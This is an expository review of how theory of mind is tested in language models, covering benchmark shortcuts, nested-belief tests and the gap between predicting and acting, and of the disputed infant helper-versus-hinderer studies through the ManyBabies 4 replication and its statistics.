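The conflicting clips rule out only the cue that they set against the goal. A model that follows a second cue, which happens to be right in five of those ten clips, would score 90.5. Testers can design clips against that cue only if they have thought of it. The maze study ran into the same limit. The calculations also depend on the assumption that people's labels follow the goal, which is a separate question.

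Models can answer some real test questions correctly without the reasoning the questions are meant to test. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined questions with four layers of belief, such as where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four people watched the cake's last move together, the answer is where the cake is. The paper therefore counted how many different events in the story a reader needs to settle the successive layers (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on). In an older test called Hi-ToM, only 3 of the 120 four-layer questions needed four different events. For 85% of the 120, the right answer was also the answer to a shorter version of the question, or the place where the object really was. The shortcut that works varies from question to question, so no single shortcut would necessarily score 85%, but most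 of these questions are a weak test of whether a model can keep track of four layers.

You et al. also checked the test behind a claim that language models had reached adult human performance on nested beliefs. They used a language model to mark up the stories and found that no statement at the three hardest levels needed a separate event for every layer. For 10 of the 21 true statements with at least three layers, the story stated the nested belief outright.

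### What behaviour can still show

Defenders of agreement can reply that every test observes behaviour, which Hu and colleagues concede. Looking inside a neural network doesn't avoid the difficulty, because a researcher who finds some pattern of activity must still decide what would count as representing a goal, and that depends on what she thinks theory of mind is. We also rely on what other people say and do to conclude that they infer goals. The objection is therefore to tests that a machine was likely to pass anyway, not to behavioural evidence in general.

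Wide generalisation is much harder to explain away. There are 810,000 ways to pair one three-digit number with another. If a model has been trained on 10,000 of these pairs and correctly multiplies the rest, it isn't looking up the answers. Hu and colleagues favour tests built on this idea, such as the AGENT benchmark. A model can learn from scenes in which an agent saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking round a pit, then be tested on scenes in which the agent goes through a hole in a barrier. A general expectation that agents save effort covers both kinds of scene, which a rule about bridges does not. Generalisation of this kind rules out many simpler explanations, though it doesn't prove that the model works as people do.

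Shared mistakes can also be informative. Two systems may both give the right answer only because it is right, but it is harder to explain why they would make the same mistakes unless they work in similar ways. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to a game where people watch someone stack lettered blocks and guess the word. It compared a heuristic that guesses from the letters stacked so far, an exact calculation over hundreds of possible words, and a mixed model that gets candidates from the letters and then discards any word that would make the builder's moves irrational. The mixed model was about as accurate as the exact one, so accuracy alone would hardly have distinguished them. But the mixed model better predicted the average and spread of people's guesses, and it explained why misleading early letters led people to guess wrong.

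This is good behavioural evidence about computation. It also complicates the example of the 100 clips, because people in the block game apparently combined cues with goal inference. A machine that matched them closely would have to combine them too.

Another reply is that a machine might reason about minds in a way that people don't. A pocket calculator multiplies, though not as a schoolchild does. The nested scheme has no obvious place for such a machine, since it counts a computation as theory-like only if people use it too. But the 2009 maze program would still be reasoning from a theory if psychologists found that people rely on cues. Computation matching is therefore too strict a test of whether a machine reasons about minds, which is a separate question from whether it reasons as people do.

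Language models probably reach human-like social judgments differently from people, if they reach them at all. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that children learn about minds partly from pretend play, shared attention and conversation, while language models learn almost entirely from text and need vastly more of it. They take this as a sign that similar scores don't imply similar computations. That seems right, though it gives no reason to think that the models can't represent beliefs. It is a reason to be careful about new situations, because two methods that agree on every scene in a test may disagree on others.

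### The dispute over language models

The dispute began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that language models could pass tests of false belief, such as the popcorn story, in which a character believes something the reader knows is false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote forty new tasks, to keep models from repeating answers from their training data. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

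In 2023, Kosinski posed a dilemma: either the tests are valid and language models have theory of mind, or the models lack it and psychologists must rethink the tests. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) describes Ullman's reply from the same year, that one can accept the tests and still doubt that a machine that passes them has theory of mind. The mirror robot illustrates the same point, and the arithmetic of the 100 clips supports it. A child who has never met a false-belief story has few ways to pass except by working out the belief. A language model has read a great many such stories, so its passing is weaker evidence of theory of mind.

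Ullman, and then Natalie Shapira and her colleagues, altered the stories and found that models that had passed the originals often failed the new versions. Others answered that many of these errors come from gaps in what the models know about the world rather than a failure to represent beliefs. For example, a model trained only on text may not know that people can see through a clear plastic bag. The altered stories alone couldn't settle the matter, since a single wrong answer fits either explanation. Newer models have long since replaced the ones tested.

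### Language models in late 2026

By October 2026, van Duijn and colleagues had reported that leading models match people on many static tests, in which the model reads a story and answers questions, but that small changes to a test can still disrupt this performance. Researchers have since moved to tests that have fewer shortcuts or require the model to act on what it infers.

HopToM, a new test by You and colleagues, has main questions that need a different event for each layer of belief. When answering directly, GPT-6 Sol got 92.0% of the one-layer questions right and 32.5% of the four-layer ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 got 69.5% and 16.0%. When the researchers let the models think at length before answering, the average over four models on the four-layer questions rose to 60.5%, far above chance. Quick answers can therefore understate what a model is able to do.

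People found the questions difficult as well. In a small pilot study, they correctly answered 6.7% of the four-layer questions, compared with 41.7% of control questions that had just as many layers but allowed a shortcut. They couldn't reread the stories, so the study doesn't show that the models are better at this than people. But the result suggests that people take shortcuts too. If most people give the shortcut answer on a test scored against human answers, a machine that takes the same shortcut will score higher than one that follows every layer correctly.

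You and colleagues also looked inside two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, whose weights anyone can download. On four-layer questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and half of Qwen's matched the right answer to a shorter version of the question. They then blocked the models' access to one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph that settled the full question made its answer far less probable. When it had given the answer to a shorter question, blocking the paragraph that settled that question usually had the largest effect. This is the kind of evidence about computation that Hu and colleagues ask for, because it shows which parts of the story the models used to reach their right and wrong answers.

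Predicting a mental state is different from acting on the prediction. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of an opponent who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. A person who notices this will play paper, but a language model may predict rock and still play scissors. Researchers call the ability to state the prediction literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's behavior to it functional theory of mind.

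In an early demonstration that involved helping, Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (*How Far Are Large Language Models from Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*, 2023) gave GPT-4 stories in which two characters want the same object soon, and one of them doesn't know that it has moved. GPT-4 answered 93% of the questions about beliefs correctly, but when asked which character it would most want to help with information, it chose the uninformed one only 50% of the time. In every story the researchers checked, at least 17 of 20 people agreed on the answer. GPT-4 did much better with a hint about where the uninformed character would look, so it evidently could use the belief but didn't infer it without prompting.

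The size of this gap in newer models varies a good deal with the test. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts models in charge of agents in a simulated house, where each agent knows different things and can send only a few messages. It includes only tasks that the agents could complete when everyone knew everything, so failures should come from trouble handling what others know, not from trouble with physical actions such as opening doors. On the hard set, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, although on average they correctly answered 45.0% of the questions about each other's knowledge.

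That comparison makes the gap look wider than it is. The researchers generated the hard set largely from examples that models had already failed, and they held actions to a stricter standard than answers by requiring each action to succeed three times in a row. On single attempts at the hard set, the model they list as Gemini-Pro completed 6.7% of the tasks and answered 63.3% of the questions, which is still a large gap. But on the standard set it completed 39.2% of the tasks and answered only 27.5% of the questions, the reverse of what one would expect if models knew more than they could act on.

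The weak point also varies. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly old model, recognised characters' mental states 99.4% of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9% of the time. Like GPT-4 in 2023, it often failed to use a belief it could identify. Guessing between the two options would have given 50%, so the model systematically favoured the wrong one. Reminding it of the character's mental state raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 63.2%.

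Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found nearly the reverse in GPT-5.4. They had it play hide-and-seek against programs whose beliefs and next moves they could calculate exactly. When they told GPT-5.4 what its opponent believed, it picked the best move in 96.3% of cases, up from 66.7%. When it had to infer the belief from the history of the game, its estimates were further from the truth than a constant guess. These figures come from a few dozen matches, but they suggest that GPT-5.4 had more trouble inferring a belief than using one.

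A good result in a game doesn't prove that a model understands the other player. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play an employee who decides whether to work or shirk while an employer decides whether to inspect. When told to predict the employer's choice first, Gemini 2.0 Flash earned considerably more, even though its predictions were less accurate than chance. Its higher earnings therefore can't have come from predicting the employer correctly.

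Sohail and colleagues fitted several models of decision-making to each player's choices. In one, the player learns only which of their own moves work. In another, the player tracks what the opponent tends to do, and in a third, the player also anticipates how the opponent will react to the player's own moves. The third fitted people best. In a version of rock-paper-scissors against opponents of increasing sophistication, GPT-5 adjusted how many steps ahead it reasoned and did better than the human players. The 2025 data show that at least one language model could act on something that works like a prediction of another player's thinking.

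Xie and colleagues caution that a fit of this kind only picks the best of the candidates tested, which may not describe what the language model is doing. Stronger evidence would come from changing a belief that a model represents and seeing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. Researchers have done this with written stories. In two small models, they found separate traces of what a character believes and what is true, and altering these traces changed the models' answers. Van Duijn and colleagues would like to see the same done during a cooperative game, where the model must consider other players' beliefs without being asked about them, but they know of nobody who has tried it.

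## Whether infants respond to helping or to movement

Infants' choices are hard to interpret for the same reason machines' answers are, since an infant can reach for the Helper without having worked out what anyone wanted. In the 2007 hill study, 26 of 28 infants reached for the Helper. Psychologists first debated why, and later debated whether infants in other laboratories would do the same.

### The collision and the bounce

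In *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* (2012), Scarf, Imuta and colleagues noticed two events in the videos released with Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom's paper that an infant might react to without understanding help. The Climber collides with whichever character comes to push it. It also bounces at the top of the hill after the Helper's push, but not at the bottom after the Hinderer's. Scarf and colleagues proposed that infants dislike the collision but like the bounce more strongly, so they reach for the Helper, which is associated with both events, rather than the Hinderer, which is associated only with the collision.

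This explains several findings. Suppose the bounce is worth +2 to an infant and the collision −1. The Helper scores +1 because its event includes both, the Hinderer scores −1, and a neutral character that touches nobody scores 0. These scores predict the preferences found in 2007, when infants chose the Helper over the neutral character and the neutral character over the Hinderer. The explanation also fits the nonsocial control, where the eyeless circle presumably never bounced and so gave infants no reason to prefer either pusher.

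The two explanations make different predictions when the bounce is removed or moved elsewhere. If infants respond to movement, they should prefer the neutral character when there is no bounce, because the Helper then scores −1. If they value helping, they should still choose the Helper. Scarf and colleagues showed the version without the bounce to eight ten-month-olds, and seven chose the neutral character.

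They then tested 48 more ten-month-olds in three groups of 16. The first group saw the Climber bounce at the top, as in the original experiment, and 12 infants chose the Helper. The second group saw the Climber stand still at the top but bounce at the bottom after the Hinderer pushed it down. In that group, 12 infants chose the Hinderer. The third group saw the Climber bounce in both places and split 8 to 8.

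Each of these results is weak evidence on its own. Twelve out of 16 is the smallest majority that counts as statistically significant, and only on a one-tailed test, which considers only departures from chance in the predicted direction. The difference between the first two groups is stronger evidence. If moving the bounce made no difference, a gap as large as 12 Helper choices against 4 would occur about once in 80 experiments.

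So the bounce probably did affect these infants' choices. Scarf and colleagues conclude that simple association could explain the 2007 results, which assumes that infants just enjoy watching the bounce. Woo (2023), in *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents*, describes the possibility that infants instead take the bounce as a sign that the Climber is happy and prefer the character that made it happy. They would then be responding to the Climber's feelings, but not to its goal. Infants could also use the bounce to infer the goal. If the Climber celebrates at the bottom of the hill, perhaps it wanted to be there and the Hinderer actually helped it.

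### Where the Climber looked

Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom replied in 2012 that infants who watched Scarf's version may not have understood what the Climber wanted. Hamlin lists three differences between the displays. The 2007 Climber's pupils pointed up the hill, but Scarf's Climber had loose pupils that gravity pulled down, so it looked downhill much of the time. Scarf's Climber went up and down at the same fast speed, so its descents could look as deliberate as its climbs. It also kept rising between the Helper's bumps and started downhill before the Hinderer touched it, as if it needed neither push. An infant who did not recognize the Climber's goal would not have seen the Helper's push as help, and might have chosen based on the bounce instead.

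That was a reasonable objection, but the reply contained no new data. Hamlin supplied some in 2015. In her first experiment, 24 infants aged 6 to 11 months watched the 2007 videos, and another 24 watched Scarf's version with the bounce at the top. Since the Climber bounced after being helped in both sets, the bounce explanation predicts that both groups would prefer the Helper. Twenty of the 24 infants chose the Helper after the 2007 videos, but only 9 of the 24 did after Scarf's.

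The second figure also fails to replicate Scarf's own result, in which 12 of 16 infants chose the Helper after seeing the same events on a stage. However, the two sets of videos differed in several ways. Only one version of Scarf's videos was available, so the Helper was always a red triangle and the Hinderer always a yellow square. If infants preferred yellow squares, that would have lowered the number who chose the Helper.

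Hamlin's second experiment used new videos to isolate the two cues. One group of 25 infants saw a Climber that looked uphill and didn't bounce, and another 25 saw one that had loose pupils and bounced. In both versions, the Climber slowed as it climbed, and on its last attempt it reached the top or the bottom only because another character bumped it there. In the first group, 19 infants chose the Helper, compared with 12 in the second.

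Hamlin concludes that the bounce is neither necessary nor sufficient for the preference. The 19 infants saw no bounce, so their choices are good evidence that it isn't necessary. The new video also left out the Climber's end-over-end tumble after the Hinderer's push, which removed one possible reason to dislike the Hinderer. Woo points out that the same result counts against the idea that infants simply prefer whoever made the Climber happy.

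The evidence that the bounce isn't sufficient is weaker. Twelve out of 25 is 48%, but with so few infants the true rate could be from about 28% to 69%. Hamlin also never put the bounce at the bottom of the hill while the Climber looked up. Scarf's most striking result came from moving the bounce to the bottom, and repeating that with a clear gaze would have tested the two explanations directly against each other. Hamlin showed that infants can prefer the Helper without a bounce, but she didn't rule out that a bounce at the bottom could make them prefer the Hinderer.

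Gaze is also a visible feature, so infants who simply like characters that push others the way those others are looking would make the same choices without supposing that the Climber wanted anything. This seems less likely than the goal explanation, because much other research suggests that infants use gaze to tell what someone is after, but the experiment doesn't exclude it. It is also odd that the infants who saw loose pupils chose at random, since the Climber had tried twice, struggled visibly and bounced at the top, which would be enough to show an adult its goal. Perhaps eyes that pointed the wrong way made the goal unclear. If so, six-to-eleven-month-olds can recognise a goal, but conflicting evidence easily confuses them.

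Hamlin also excluded 53 of the 151 infants who took part in the two experiments, about half of those for fussiness. Of the excluded infants, 34 were in the versions with loose pupils and 19 were in the versions with an uphill gaze. The exclusions may not have biased the results, but they make the comparison between the groups less secure than the counts suggest.

### Beyond the bounce

By then the social explanation also had support from shows other than the hill show. In 2011 Hamlin and Wynn introduced a box show, in which a puppet struggles to lift the lid of a transparent box with a toy inside. The Helper lifts the lid with the puppet, and the Hinderer slams it shut. Twelve of 16 nine-month-olds chose the Helper. In their ball show, a puppet drops a ball and needs another character to give it back.

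Scarf and colleagues reply that these shows also have striking movements, and that changing them would probably shift infants' choices, but they give no experiment to support this. Infants showed no such preference when a pair of pliers struggled with the box instead of a puppet, which is evidence against one obvious candidate, the slammed lid.

In a later experiment by Hamlin, eight-month-olds preferred a character that tried and failed to help over one that tried and failed to hinder. This is harder to explain by association with pleasant events, because the failed Helper was paired with the bad outcome and the failed Hinderer with the good one. If these results are sound, movement alone is a poor explanation of infants' choices. But they came largely from one group of researchers using small samples, so the dispute shifted from how to explain the preference to the more basic question of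 whether other groups could find it.

### Attempts to repeat the finding

In 2010 the original team, Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, showed the hill show to three-month-olds, who are too young to reach, and then timed how long they looked at each character. The infants looked at the Helper for 13.1 seconds and the Hinderer for 6.2. They also looked much longer at a neutral character than at the Hinderer (12.3 seconds against 2.9), but about equally at the Helper and a neutral character. The team concluded that an aversion to hindering develops before a liking for helping. Scarf and colleagues suggest instead that infants this young don't yet enjoy the bounce.

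Independent laboratories had less success. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, ran the box show twice in Budapest with nine-month-olds. The first time, they followed the published method, and 15 of 24 infants chose the Helper. They then asked Hamlin for advice, and she sent a detailed script and video examples, which a new team of experimenters used with new puppets. This time 12 of 24 infants chose the Helper, and 17 chose the puppet on their right.

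Hamlin suggested some reasons for the difference. In her hindering event, the puppet jumped off the box about a second after the lid slammed, paused, and later put its head down, as though it had given up and was unhappy. In Budapest the puppet made these movements without a break, so infants may have thought that the slam had thrown it to the ground. The Budapest boxes were also smaller, which made it less obvious that the Helper was doing the work.

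She may be right, but she identified these details after the results were known, and no study had shown that any of them mattered. Relying on them would also narrow the original claim, because an infant who recognises help only when a pause lasts about a second has a much more fragile ability than the one the 2007 paper proposed as a foundation for moral thought.

Nighbor, Kohn and colleagues (2017), in *Stability of infants’ preference for prosocial others*, also used the box show but had each infant choose five times. On the first choice, 13 of 20 infants took the Helper. Only 5 of those 13 took it again on the second, and no infant took it all five times. Nighbor and colleagues argue that a robust preference should last longer. They suspect that infants were partly reaching for a favourite side, because 9 infants chose the same side at least four times out of five, whereas only 2 chose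 the Helper that often.

Coin flips would have produced similar numbers. An infant choosing at random would pick the Helper at least four times in five with a probability of 6/32, so about 4 of 20 infants should do so by luck. The probability of choosing the same side at least four times is twice as high, because that side can be either left or right, so 7 or 8 of 20 should do so by luck. The study is therefore weak evidence of a side bias, although the choices look random. Being asked the same question five times may also have confused the infants, as the researchers admit, or made them curious about the other puppet.

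Whatever the infants saw in the show, most of their parents readily recognised its events as social. When asked what it was about, 14 of the 19 who answered used words such as "helping", "good" or "mean".

Probably the most informative failed replication published by the end of 2020 is *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020). Woo and Hamlin gave the researchers computer animations of the hill show. Schlingloff and colleagues piloted the procedure with 24 infants, sent Hamlin the recordings, and made the changes she asked for. They started the real test only after she confirmed that the procedure was close enough to the original. Of 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, 16 chose the Helper.

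In these animations the Climber looked uphill and came to rest at the top without bouncing, much as it did in the version for which Hamlin reported in 2015 that 19 of 25 infants chose the Helper. The obvious objection to Scarf's display therefore doesn't apply. Other objections do apply, because the infants were older than Hamlin's and all of them saw six events instead of watching until they lost interest. Their looking time fell by 22% over the six events, well below the 50% drop that Hamlin normally requires. But infants whose looking time fell further were no more likely to choose the Helper.

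Woo and Hamlin's own results with the animations were also mixed. In one sample, 23 of 32 infants chose the Helper, a significant preference. The Helper was the choice of 21 of 32 eight-month-olds and 15 of 32 ten-month-olds, but neither result was significant. In 2007, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds had chosen the Helper. A lack of unwritten laboratory know-how can hardly explain the null results, since they came from the laboratory that has it.

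Cowell and Decety (2015) found no preference on the hill show, but they were also recording brain activity, and the long sessions may have tired or distracted the infants. Scola and colleagues (2015) found a preference with the ball show in two groups of toddlers. Shimizu and colleagues (2018) also used the ball show and found a weaker preference at 15 to 18 months but none in younger infants. Researchers also count Chae and Song (2018) as a success, but that study is about what infants expect an agent to do, not which agent they prefer.

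| Study | Age | Show | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2010) | 3 months | Hill | Looking time | 13.1 s at Helper, 6.2 s at Hinderer |
| Salvadori and colleagues, first attempt | 9 months | Box | Reach | 15 of 24 chose Helper |
| Salvadori and colleagues, second attempt | 9 months | Box | Reach | 12 of 24 chose Helper |
| Cowell and Decety (2015) | 12–24 months | Hill | Choice | About half of 54 chose Helper |
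| Scola and colleagues (2015) | 12–36 months | Ball | Choice | Preference for Helper |
| Nighbor and colleagues | 5–16 months | Box | First of five reaches | 13 of 20 chose Helper |
| Shimizu and colleagues (2018) | Up to 18 months | Ball | Choice | Preference only at 15–18 months |
| Schlingloff and colleagues | 14–16 months | Hill (animated) | Reach | 16 of 32 chose Helper |

Both independent studies that found a preference for the helper used the ball show, and all those that didn't used the hill or the box. The infants who showed a preference were also mostly older, but age doesn't seem to fully explain the difference, since Schlingloff's infants were about 15 months old and showed no preference. Infants may respond more to giving and taking than to other kinds of help, or they may see a character that hands over a ball as a better playmate, regardless of whether it helped the puppet.

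### How much a failure counts

Even if infants do prefer helpers, a small replication will often fail to find a statistically significant preference. In *Changing the logic of replication*, Margoni and Shepperd (2020) simulated 10,000 experiments with 16 infants each, assuming that 64% of infants choose the Helper. About three quarters of the experiments found no significant preference, and in 18% of them, half the infants or fewer chose the Helper.

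They also calculated how far a replication's result could differ from the original's through sampling alone. If 12 of 16 infants choose the Helper in the first study, a second study of 24 infants could reasonably find anywhere from 10 to 23 doing so. Both of Salvadori's results fall in that range, so by this standard neither contradicts the original. But the range is wide because 16 infants is a small sample, so falling within it is only weak evidence that the finding held up. For a study the size of Schlingloff's, the 2007 hill result gives a range starting at 59%, and Schlingloff's 50% falls below it.

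The four reaching tests by Salvadori, Nighbor and Schlingloff included 100 infants in total, and 56 of them chose the Helper. The margin of error runs from about 46% to 66%, which is compatible with either no preference or a modest one. It rules out rates close to the 93% found in 2007, or the 83% that Hamlin later calculated from 215 infants across her hill, ball and box studies. If half of Cowell and Decety's 54 infants chose the Helper, adding them lowers the figure to 54%, with an upper limit of about 62%.

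### The 2018 meta-analysis

The meta-analysis *Infants' evaluation of prosocial and antisocial agents* (Margoni and Surian, 2018) combined 61 results from 26 published and unpublished reports into one estimate, covering 1,244 children aged 4 to 32 months. The children either chose by hand between a character that had behaved well and one that had behaved badly, or decided which of them to help or give something to. On average, 68% favoured the good character, with a margin of error from 64% to 72%, and age made no detectable difference.

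The average also includes shows that aren't about helping. It was 77% for shows about giving and taking, 69% for fair and unfair sharing, and 63% for helping and hindering. Margoni and Surian classify Scola's ball show as giving and taking, which fits the split between the independent successes and failures.

They then looked for publication bias, the tendency for striking results to be published more often than null results. Small studies are less precise than large ones, so their results should scatter widely on both sides of the average. If many small studies report strong preferences and few report weak or reversed ones, some of the weaker results may have gone unpublished. A method called trim and fill estimates how many studies would make the scatter symmetrical, adds them and recalculates the average. It added 11 studies and lowered the estimate from 68% to 64%, with a margin from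 60% to 69%.

The correction assumes that missing studies caused the lopsided scatter. Real differences between the studies could also have caused it, for example if the smallest studies happened to use the most effective shows. The correction also applies to all 61 results together, so the 63% for helping and hindering is uncorrected. Allowing for publication bias would presumably lower it.

Margoni and Surian found another possible sign of missing studies. Of the 61 results, 24 came from samples of exactly 16 infants, and in 8 of these exactly 12 infants chose the good character, the minimum for significance on a one-tailed test. If 71% of infants really preferred the good character, the rate Margoni and Surian used for comparison, about 5 of the 24 samples would be expected to have exactly 12 anyway, so the 8 are less suspicious than they seem. Their formal test showed that the 24 results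 as a whole don't fit a single underlying rate. Unpublished failures or real differences between the shows could explain that.

Larger samples also tended to produce weaker preferences, as one would expect if small studies exaggerate the effect. But this trend depended on two samples, Cowell and Decety's 54 infants and an unpublished group of 62, and disappeared without them. Nearly all the other samples had 32 infants or fewer, so the remaining data could hardly show whether larger samples produce weaker preferences.

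About half the results Margoni and Surian analyzed came from Hamlin and her collaborators, who found an average preference of 71%, compared with 64% for other researchers. The difference fell just short of significance, but became significant when Margoni and Surian excluded studies of fairness, which Hamlin's group hadn't investigated.

Such a gap could have several causes. Hamlin's group may be better at keeping infants attentive and presenting the puppets, and some of that skill may be missing from the written methods. The group may have published its successes more readily than its failures, although it did share unpublished null results with Margoni and Surian. Experimenters who expect a preference may also influence infants without meaning to, so in Hamlin's later studies the person offering the choice didn't know which character had helped. The groups also used different mixtures of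 shows, and the comparison didn't adjust for this. The seven-point gap isn't enough to determine which of these is responsible, and it isn't evidence of misconduct.

The meta-analysis also cannot settle the original dispute between Scarf and Hamlin. If infants like a bounce, and the bounce usually follows help, most of them will choose the Helper. Adding more studies with the same flaw would make the estimate more precise but would not show whether infants are responding to the help or the bounce. Only experiments that separate the two can show that. Scarf's and Hamlin's experiments tried to, with groups of 8 to 25 infants.

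An average of 64% could also arise if every infant slightly prefers the Helper, or if 28% reliably choose it and the other 72% choose at random. In the second case, half of the random choosers (36% of all infants) would also pick the Helper, which brings the total to 64%. Telling these possibilities apart requires more than one choice from each infant, and of the studies described here, only Nighbor's collected repeated choices.

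Margoni and Shepperd calculated that a study would need about 100 infants to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 64%. No sample in the 2018 meta-analysis was close to that size. A later update, *Infants’ Social Evaluations Revisited*, draws on 181 results, but pooling more small studies doesn't remove publication bias. Margoni and Surian had called for larger studies from independent laboratories, and Schlingloff and colleagues for a joint study by many laboratories. *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* later reported such a joint study, with 567 infants.

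## The 37-lab replication and how its null result is read

The joint study, ManyBabies 4, was the fourth project of the ManyBabies network, whose infant laboratories agree on one experiment, run it in parallel and pool their data. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* reports the results. Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months, a range that covers both age groups in the 2007 hill study. Hamlin was first author on the 2007 study and senior author on this one.

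The project was a registered report, meaning a journal reviewed and accepted the plan before the laboratories collected their data. The researchers couldn't choose their main analysis after seeing the results, and the journal couldn't reject the paper for finding no effect. These safeguards matter because small studies with striking results may have been the most likely to be published in this field.

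Every laboratory showed the same videos, modelled on the ones that had worked for Hamlin in 2015, so differences in puppeteering could not affect the result. Infants in the social condition saw the hill show. In the nonsocial condition, as in the 2007 control, the same kind of pushes moved an inanimate object. Each infant saw one condition and then chose between the two pushers by hand.

| Condition | Infants | Chose Helper or upward pusher | Share | Margin of error |
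|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social | 302 | 149 | 49.34% | 44% to 55% |
| Nonsocial | 265 | 148 | 55.85% | 50% to 62% |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the margins from those counts. Neither share differed significantly from chance or from the other. The larger share was in the condition that involved no helping.

### How strong the evidence for no effect is

A result that isn't significant can mean that there is no effect or that there is too little data to see one. A Bayes factor helps to tell these apart by comparing how well two hypotheses predicted the data:

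BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | an effect)

A Bayes factor of 1 means the data were equally probable with or without an effect. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of no effect means the data were ten times as probable if there was no effect, which many researchers call strong evidence. Lucca and colleagues report Bayes factors of over 100 and of 10.23, both in favour of no effect.

The size of a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the hypothesis assumes. If the hypothesis is that 64% of infants prefer the Helper, then 149 Helper choices out of 302 are about 700,000 times as probable under random choice as under that hypothesis. If it is 55%, the ratio is only about 7, and if it is 52%, the ratio is about 1.5, which is hardly evidence at all. In practice, researchers use a prior that spreads the hypothesis over many possible effect sizes and gives more weight to those they expect.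 A very large Bayes factor in favor of random choice in this study is therefore strong evidence against the kind of preference that earlier work had led people to expect, but much weaker evidence against a slight one.

The prior can also make the model's estimate of the preference misleading. Lucca and colleagues used an informative prior, which here was the expectation from earlier research that infants prefer the Helper. The model's coefficient for the preference combines that expectation with the new data. Suppose the expectation carries as much weight as 300 earlier infants, 192 of whom (64%) chose the Helper. Adding the new study's 149 out of 302 gives 341 out of 602, or 57%. Someone who read only the combined figure would think the study had found a modest preference, although slightly fewer than half of its infants chose the Helper. The Bayes factor doesn't mislead in this way, because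 a hypothesis loses support when its predictions don't match the data.

### Excluded infants and a published correction

The analysis excluded 451 of the 1,018 infants, or 44%. That is a high rate, though Hamlin excluded 35% in the two 2015 experiments. The exclusions could have hidden a real preference only if the excluded infants were more likely to prefer the Helper than those who stayed. That seems unlikely, because infants who sit through the videos and make a clear choice are, if anything, more likely to have understood what they saw.

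Inattention among the remaining infants doesn't explain the result either. Infants who habituated had watched until their interest fell by a set amount, so they had presumably taken in the events. Of these infants, 47.88% chose the Helper in the social condition, and 59.51% chose the upward pusher in the nonsocial one. Taken alone, the second figure would occur by chance slightly less than once in 100 experiments if infants had no preference. If the effect is real, infants may mildly prefer things that push upward, which the 2007 control seemed to rule out. But it comes from one subgroup in an exploratory analysis, where chance is likely to produce some unusual result, so it is better treated as a hint.

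The paper contained an error in its comparison of infants who habituated with those who didn't. It reported that habituated infants were generally more likely to choose the Helper or upward pusher (53.29% versus 49.21%). Lucca, Yuen, Wang and colleagues (2025) withdrew that claim in *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”*. The model had coded the social condition as 1 and the nonsocial condition as 0. With that coding, the coefficient for habituation describes only the condition coded 0, so the reported effect applied only to the nonsocial condition.

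In the nonsocial condition, about 60% of habituated infants chose the upward pusher, compared with about 43% of the others. In the social condition the difference was reversed, at about 48% and 55%. These differences largely cancelled out when the researchers coded the conditions as 0.5 and −0.5, which made the coefficient describe the average of the two. The coefficient fell from 0.70 to 0.20, with an uncertainty interval from −0.25 to 0.63. The Bayes factor of 1.73 in favour of no effect is too close to 1 to settle whether habituation matters. The correction left the main results and conclusions unchanged.

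Infants looked longer after the social events than after the nonsocial ones. They evidently noticed some difference between a Climber that moved by itself and an object that didn't, so they weren't ignoring the videos. But this doesn't show that they understood the Climber's goal, because eyes and self-propelled movement hold infants' attention anyway.

### Chance, a weaker preference or the wrong video

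The simplest reading is that the 2007 finding was a false positive, though probably not one produced by luck alone. If infants chose at random, at least 26 out of 28 would reach for the Helper in about 1.5 of every million experiments. Even if the true rate were 55%, the highest that ManyBabies 4 comfortably allows, this would happen in about one of every 67,000. No plausible number of unpublished attempts would make that likely. Something else in the original experiment must have influenced the infants' choices, whether it was the helping, another feature of the show such as the bounce, or an unintended cue from an adult. Parents in the main 2007 experiment could see the puppets while their infants chose, and ManyBabies 4 can't show whether that made a difference.

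Lucca and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the effect may be absent, weaker than earlier estimates suggested, or later to develop. A weaker effect is possible only if it is far weaker. Detecting a 55% preference with 80% power would take nearly 800 infants, and detecting a 52% preference would take about 4,900. If the preference is that slight, nobody could learn much about it from groups of 16, and most infants who reach for the Helper would be doing so by chance.

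Older infants might still prefer helpers, but that would not support the original claim, because the infants in the 2007 study were six and ten months old. Schlingloff and colleagues tested 15-month-olds with an animated hill show, using a procedure that Hamlin had approved, and those infants also chose at random.

It remains possible that infants of this age do prefer helpers but this video did not elicit the preference. Michael Frank, a Stanford psychologist and a co-author on the project, argued soon after the paper appeared that this possibility should be taken seriously.

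### A thousand infants and one set of videos

Frank (2024), in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4*, calls the project a success and thinks that poor implementation or measurement is unlikely to explain the null result. But he points out that the project, despite testing a thousand infants, used only one version of the hill show. The videos may have been too fast, for instance, as some people have suggested. Frank considers it very reasonable to think that infants may prefer helpers after all, and that psychologists haven't yet worked out which displays reliably reveal the preference.

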